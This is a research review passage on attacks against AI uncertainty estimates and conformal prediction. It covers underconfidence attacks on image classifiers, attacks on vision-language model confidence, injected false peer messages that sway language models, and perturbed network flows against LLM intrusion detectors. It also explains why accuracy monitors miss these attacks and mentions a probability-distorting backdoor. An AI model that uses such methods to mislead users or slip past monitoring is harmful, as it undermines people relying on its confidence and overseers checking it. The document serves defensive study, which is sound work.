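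Obadinma and colleagues also proposed compression scaling, a defence that moves low confidences into a higher range. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the ECE under attack was 0.218 with compression scaling and 0.643 with temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a network. But if the scaling preserves the order of the confidences, it would not help a conformal set with t above 0.5, because the defender would compute the new threshold from the scaled scores and the same images would fall below it.

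The other response is to certify calibration. According to Obadinma and colleagues, 2023 work by Emde and colleagues bounds the worst calibration error that an attack can cause. Emde and colleagues returned to the subject in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Such a bound doesn't protect conformal sets. If a network has 95% accuracy and t = 0.97, an attack that moves its confidence to exactly 0.95 on every image produces zero calibration error but makes every LAC set empty.

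### Attacks on other uncertainty estimates

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) changed uncertainty in the same direction on every input, whether or not the prediction was correct, so their attacker needs no true labels. They defined an overconfidence attack and an underconfidence attack but implemented only the overconfidence attack. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) described the 2023 paper's treatment of the underconfidence attack as purely theoretical.

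Their most effective version pushes the averaged prediction towards the label that already ranks highest. Under LAC, this would make the true label more likely to stay in the set where the prediction is correct, and would remove it only where the prediction is wrong.

They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images from classes the network hadn't been trained on, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As the attack budget grew, the uncertainty measures began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Conformal coverage doesn't apply to an image whose true class isn't among the network's labels, but a set with a single confident label would still mislead a user.

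Ledda and colleagues (2023) found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tried, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) found them more resilient than single networks, but the experiments compared different things. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles of five with dropout on CIFAR-10, using 150 steps of PGD, and measured how far the variance of the predictions fell. Galil and El-Yaniv used a single-step attack on ImageNet and assessed the ranking of correct and wrong answers. The ensembles' advantage in the 2021 tests was small at the larger white-box budget, which suggests that they offer little protection against strong attacks.

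Dirichlet-based models estimate uncertainty in a single pass. They output a positive number for each label, which works like a count of evidence. Each label's share of the total is its probability, and the total measures the overall evidence. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four such models to make familiar images look unfamiliar, or the reverse. They did not require the predicted label to stay the same. The models had to separate familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. When the familiar images were perturbed by an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 54–83% to 18–29%.

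This kind of attack can leave a conformal set unchanged. Evidence of 80, 15 and 5 for three labels gives the same probabilities as evidence of 16, 3 and 1, so LAC and APS return the same sets even though the second case has a fifth of the evidence. A conformal score that used the total evidence would be vulnerable to the attack.

Kopetzki and colleagues trained their models on uncertainty attacks as a defence, but found it hard to make them robust on familiar and unfamiliar data at the same time. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* omits this defence and describes those of Obadinma and colleagues as the only ones proposed.

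### Vision-language models in 2026

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended the attack to models that answer questions about images in free text. The attacker has full access to the model and changes only the image, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After the search, they save the image in ordinary 8-bit form, regenerate the whole answer and reject the image if any byte of the answer changes. This removes the doubt about rounding that applies to the smallest white-box budgets used in 2021.

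The tests covered seven ways of reading confidence from a model, including token probabilities and small classifiers trained on its internal states. Across four models and three benchmarks, a correct answer typically had a 72% to 83% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced this chance to 9% or less.

Another version of the attack does not need true labels. The attacker assumes that confident answers are correct, lowers confidence on those and raises it on the rest. The chance of a correct ranking still dropped to between 26% and 46%, below the 50% expected from random ranking. The test covered only two of the seven measures.

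These attacks can severely harm a working system. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 10% of wrong answers passed on clean images. Under attack, up to 84.8% of the wrong answers that the threshold had rejected got through. In one case, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

Most of the effect does not depend on large changes in the output probabilities. Limiting the change in the next-token distribution to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2 nats at every position left 62% of the reversal. By Pinsker's inequality, any one token's probability can then change by at most 0.32. If the conformal score is based on token probabilities, that can be enough to move a label across the threshold. The limit does not bound changes in a score computed from internal states, so the same attack could do more damage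 to that kind of score.

The cited evidence for text-only language models is less direct. It includes a 2024 backdoor, planted during training, that distorts the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, and a 2025 study in which rewording the prompt made uncertainty estimates less reliable.

### Why an accuracy monitor sees nothing

A company cannot detect ACE by checking its model's accuracy, because the attack leaves every predicted label unchanged. The error rate for each class and any other statistic computed from predicted and true labels also stay the same.

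Tools that look for altered inputs also do worse. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100, scoring them on a scale where 50% is guessing. The detectors scored between 90% and 100% against ordinary Square Attack, but 54%, 71% and 90% against the underconfidence version, so one remained useful.

An operator may be able to detect a large attack from the model's confidence values, without knowing any true labels. The maximum miscalibration attack, for example, reduced the CIFAR-100 ResNet's average confidence from 91.6% to 50.2%. An attacker who altered only a few images would hardly change the average.

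An operator who has true labels for checking accuracy can also use them to compute conformal coverage. A drop in coverage would show that an attack had removed true labels from their prediction sets, and counting empty and oversized sets would reveal much of the remaining damage. With 1,000 labelled images, coverage near 90% varies by about one percentage point by chance, so the coverage check can detect only attacks that lower coverage by several points.

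## Language models misled by other agents, and altered network traffic

A language model's confidence in an answer depends on everything in its context, so an attacker can lower it without changing the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, a September 2026 paper by Yibo Hu and Hanyu Su, measures how this affects conformal sets. The defender calibrates on questions the model answers alone. At test time, each question comes with messages from six invented peers who all give the same wrong answer. The attacker needs a way to insert text that looks like other agents' answers, but doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights.

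Researchers already knew that models often give in to such peers. In an earlier study, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, showed it simulated peer answers and then asked it for a final decision. The later paper examines whether the coverage guarantee still holds.

### Coverage with six false peers

The main test uses four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The score is LAC. Hu and Su split the data in half at random 2,000 times. Each time, they set one threshold for all four models from the solo scores in one half and measure coverage on the other.

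| Coverage target | Answering alone | With six wrong peers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (α = 0.10) | 90.0% | 73.9% | 16.1 points |
| 95% (α = 0.05) | 95.0% | 86.4% | 8.6 points |
| 99% (α = 0.01) | about 100% | about 100% | none |

At the 99% target, the threshold is so loose that the sets contain nearly every option. Coverage at the 90% target rose to about 94% when the peers disagreed with each other or all gave the correct answer, so the presence of peers does not in itself lower coverage. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer.

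The result for the main test varied by only about 0.3 points over three runs, but the runs changed only the peers' messages, not the questions, so this is weak evidence of how the loss would vary with other questions. The models date from 2024, and the tests include no commercial system. Within the Qwen family, greater size gave little protection. With its own threshold, the 32-billion-parameter version fell to 63.0%, compared with about 61% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

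### True answers that leave the set and true answers that enter it

Let s₀ be the score of the correct answer when the model answers alone, and s₁ its score after the model has read the peers' messages. Then

coverage lost = P(s₀ ≤ q̂ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q̂ < s₀)

The first term is the share of questions whose correct answer drops out of the set, and the second is the share whose correct answer enters it. Questions whose correct answer stays on the same side of the threshold don't change coverage. If the sets cover nine of ten questions, and the peers push three correct answers out and bring one in, coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

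In the first of the three runs, 19.8% of correct answers dropped out of the prediction sets and 3.2% entered, a net loss of 16.6 points. (The paper's text describes the 19.8% as a share of covered questions, but the subtraction works only if both figures are shares of all questions.) The net loss would equal the measured coverage gap for any change in the scores, so the match is not evidence for anything. Separating the two figures is useful because coverage alone reflects only their difference. With disagreeing peers, 2.0% dropped out and 6.1% entered, which explains why coverage rose.

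False peers can bring a correct answer into the set when the model alone is confident in a wrong answer other than the one the peers give. The peers draw probability away from the model's answer, and some of it goes to the correct one. These additions offset some of the removals, so the net loss understates how many correct answers the pressure removes. The worst-case attacker assumed in the provable floors for images never helps the defender in this way.

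The number of correct answers excluded from the prediction sets depends on the threshold and on how far other agents sway the model. The shared threshold admits any option with a probability of at least 0.0004. With four options, a correct answer can fall below this threshold only if another option has become more probable, but the model's answer can change without reducing coverage. The table compares the models at the 90% coverage target.

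| Model | Answers switched to the peers' | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.2% | 0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |

Llama appears immune under the shared threshold, even though it changed its answer on almost half of the questions. It seldom gives any option a probability below 0.0004, whereas the other three models give the correct answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions, even when they answer alone. Those questions loosen the shared threshold for all four models. When Llama has its own threshold, an option needs a probability of at least 0.0126 to enter the prediction set, and Llama's coverage drops to 72%.

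### The questions that lose the most

Hu and Su also average the four models' probabilities and treat the result as a single predictor. The averaged probabilities are less extreme, and an option needs a probability of about 0.10 to enter the set. In this test, one of the six peers had a title such as "committee chair", although adding a title made almost no difference in the main experiment. The table divides the questions by the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer without peers.

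| Share of questions, from least to most confident | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Top 30% | 100% | 97.3% |
| All | 90.1% | 75.7% |

Coverage in the second row falls by 40 points because its correct answers were only just inside the set. Coverage in the lowest tenth was already low, so it had little room to fall. The paper calls the overall coverage of 75.7% reassuring, which is odd because the target is 90% and an operator with a few hundred labelled answers would notice the fall. The damage would be much harder to see in the average if only a few questions came with false peers. If only those in the second row did, overall coverage would fall by four points.

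The figure of 47.4% comes from few questions. The run had 1,200 model-question pairs, or 300 questions for the averaged predictor. Half of them are test data, so the second row has about 15 questions in each split, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 20 points across splits. A drop of 40 points is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Under APS, coverage on the corresponding questions hardly changed, because the sets contained about 4.0 of the 4 options. The APS threshold was 0.9997, so a set could exclude the correct answer only if that answer and the options ranked below it had almost no probability between them. One possible cause of such a high threshold is the simpler version of APS, with u = 1. In that version, a correct answer with a probability of 0.9999 also scores 0.9999, so a model's confident correct answers push the threshold towards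 1.

### Is the transcript part of the input?

Hu and Su say the input never changes, because the question is the same in calibration and testing. A critic could reply that the transcript is also part of the input, since the model reads it, and that the experiment shows only that calibration on one kind of input fails on another.

They answer that the defender offers a guarantee about questions and calibrates on questions. They add that enlarging the input would not restore the guarantee, because it would turn the problem into a covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs. A known correction for covariate shift exists, but it requires the ratio of each transcript's frequency in testing to its frequency in calibration. The attacker writes the transcripts and can change them after the defender has estimated that ratio.

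The second answer is stronger than the first, which is mostly about naming. An image attacker clearly changes the input, and coverage fails there for the same reason.

The objection has more force when applied to calibration. A system that will read other agents' answers should be calibrated on questions that come with such answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, do this. They let three models debate, average the probabilities that the models state, and calibrate on the averages. A later version of *From Debate to Decision* argues explicitly that the output of the whole system is the right thing to calibrate, not the individual agents. Hu and Su borrow the averaging but calibrate on solo answers, so they do not measure how the original system would fare with a lying agent in the debate. (They do report that a system meant to pass uncertain questions to a person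 sometimes acted on the false answer instead.)

Calibrating on honest debates might not help. Correct peers improved the correct answers' scores, so a threshold tuned to those scores would be stricter, and false peers would then push more correct answers out of the prediction sets. But Wang and colleagues found that even in honest debates, the models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they initially disagreed. Such cases loosen the threshold. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

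### Repairs for the threshold

Hu and Su tried two standard repairs. The first, weighted conformal prediction, weights each calibration example by the ratio described above. If the input is the question alone, the ratio is 1 for every question and the method changes nothing. The second gives each model its own threshold. This corrects the misleading result for Llama, but three of the four models still miss the 90% target by a wide margin (see the table of models). It helps more at the 95% target, bringing Qwen to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%.

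Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage, as it does for images. For the averaged predictor, overall coverage returned to 90.0%, and coverage in the second row of the confidence table rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. The probability an option needs to enter the set fell from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

They argue that this is not a practical defence, because the defender would have to know which questions the attacker will choose, and could then discard them. This overstates the difficulty, because a defender could use the looser threshold for every question. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proves that when a system can run in several configurations, computing a threshold for each and using the loosest maintains coverage in all of them.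 Using the looser threshold for every question would, however, produce larger sets on questions nobody has attacked. The defender would also still have to know what kind of transcript the attacker will write, since a more persuasive one than those in the calibration data could lower coverage again.

In their own experiments, which involve no attacker, they calibrated eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They then changed only the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. For models running in one fixed configuration, coverage was 90.2% when they had been calibrated in that configuration and averaged 63.9% when they had been calibrated in a different one. A fall in coverage is therefore weak evidence of an attack on a language-model system until the operator has ruled out a change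 of settings.

### What a changed traffic record must satisfy

Network security is a fairer test of the weighting method because the input does change. Li fine-tuned language models to read a text summary of one network connection, called a flow, and choose among five labels, such as denial of service. The score is again LAC, with the probabilities of the five labels' text rescaled to sum to one.

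The test alters each flow in three steps:

1. Draw a random change for every feature the attacker controls, up to a budget ε measured on a scale that normalises each feature.
2. Convert the result back to ordinary units, and enforce whole numbers, valid categories and the limits seen in the data.
3. Recompute the features that depend on the changed ones, including totals, averages, rates and durations.

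A flow of 10 packets in 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets a second. If the attacker sends 14 packets in the same time, the rate must be recomputed as 7. Recomputed features can move by more than the budget ε, so the budget limits only the changes the attacker proposes, not the final record.

The number of features the attacker controls depends on the benchmark. The related paper *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) lists 14 such features for CIC-IDS-2018, including the destination port, the packets and bytes sent, and several flags. It lists 25 for HIKARI-2021 and 27 for RT-IoT2022, which records traffic from connected devices.

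### Coverage and set size on altered traffic

The table gives coverage for a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B with a target of 95%, averaged over three samples of 300 calibration and 300 test flows.

| Benchmark | ε | Clean calibration | Weighted | Calibrated on altered flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.30 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
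| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.30 | 36.1% | 35.3% | 96.8% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.15 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.30 | 8.0% | 50.9% | 94.2% |

Weighting fails here because clean and altered flows overlap so little that a few calibration examples receive nearly all the weight. On RT-IoT2022 at ε = 0.30, coverage in the three samples was 16%, 73% and 64%.

Coverage of 9% is remarkable because the changes are random, not chosen by an attacker to do harm. Coverage is this low partly because models trained only on clean flows handle noise poorly. In the July paper, adding noisy copies to the training data made predictions far more stable on two of the three benchmarks. The paper did not measure conformal coverage, so it is unknown how much of the coverage loss this training would prevent.

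The results in the last column of the table required large prediction sets on two benchmarks, CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022. On CIC-IDS-2018, the true label was among the model's top four for only 92% of the altered flows, so the sets averaged 4.2 of the five labels at ε = 0.15 and 4.5 at ε = 0.30. On RT-IoT2022, the sets had to be large because the altered flows reduced the model's accuracy to about 15%, worse than guessing among five labels. On HIKARI-2021, the true label stayed among the model's top two for every altered flow, and the sets contained close to one label.

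Here too, coverage was lower for some groups than on average. After calibration on altered flows, coverage of some rare attack types was as low as 48% on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised coverage in those worst cases to 98% and 94%. This works for attack types because the calibration data include their labels. The same method can't be used for the language model's low-confidence questions, because grouping them by the correct answer's probability requires knowing the correct answer.

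Li then let the attacker try 20 random changes per flow and keep the one that gave the true label the worst score. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage with the altered-flow threshold fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. When the attacker instead used a substitute model to choose among 20 changes, the attack overturned 66% to 72% of the correct predictions, but coverage stayed near 95%.

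Clean calibration did far worse against the search. On RT-IoT2022, coverage fell to between 0% and 0.6% for all three models tested. Qwen3-8B's sets averaged about 0.8 labels, and nearly all were empty or held only wrong labels.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot change

The second defence drops every feature the attacker can alter, along with every feature computed from those. If the score uses only the remaining features, the attacked flow and the original produce the same set, so coverage is the same as without an attack. Li finds the dependent features by applying random changes and removing every feature whose value differs afterwards.

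On RT-IoT2022, the filter left five fields. In all nine runs, the text the model read was identical before and after the attack, so coverage did not change. This confirms that the filter works as designed, but it is not an independent test of robustness. The filter also reduced accuracy on clean traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%, and increased the average set size from about 0.95 labels to between 1.10 and 1.44. When it removed only the directly controlled features and kept those computed from them, the attack still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

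The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to change the five features the model still uses, which is doubtful for one of them, the duration of the flow. The paper's introduction lists durations among the features that adversaries can influence, and an attacker could keep a connection open longer. The other four features describe the remote host's replies, which an attacker might also influence by requesting more data. The experiment edits records in a table, so it cannot test either possibility.

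### Budgets without a common unit

For images, a norm measures changes to every pixel in the same unit, and the provable lower bounds depend on this. Network traffic features can be put on a common scale only roughly. If a packet count runs from 0 to 100,000, a budget of 0.15 of each feature's range allows a change of 15,000 packets, but a flag coded as 0 or 1 and rounded to the nearest value cannot change at all.

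Smoothing can still guarantee a minimum coverage if noise is added only to the features the attacker controls. Changing each of 14 such features by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 3.74ε. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a 95% coverage target and the single-copy formula from the work on images, the guaranteed minimum is about 82% at ε = 0.05 but only 27% at the ε = 0.15 used in the conformal tests. This calculation ignores the recomputed features.

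A change to a transcript has no length to put into the formula. Six short messages lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the threat model doesn't limit the content of a seventh. The exact defence still applies. If the system computes its conformal set from the question alone, no transcript can change the set, and calibrating on solo answers is correct. However, the system loses any information honest agents could have contributed, much as a classifier that ignores a graph's edges loses information from neighbouring nodes.
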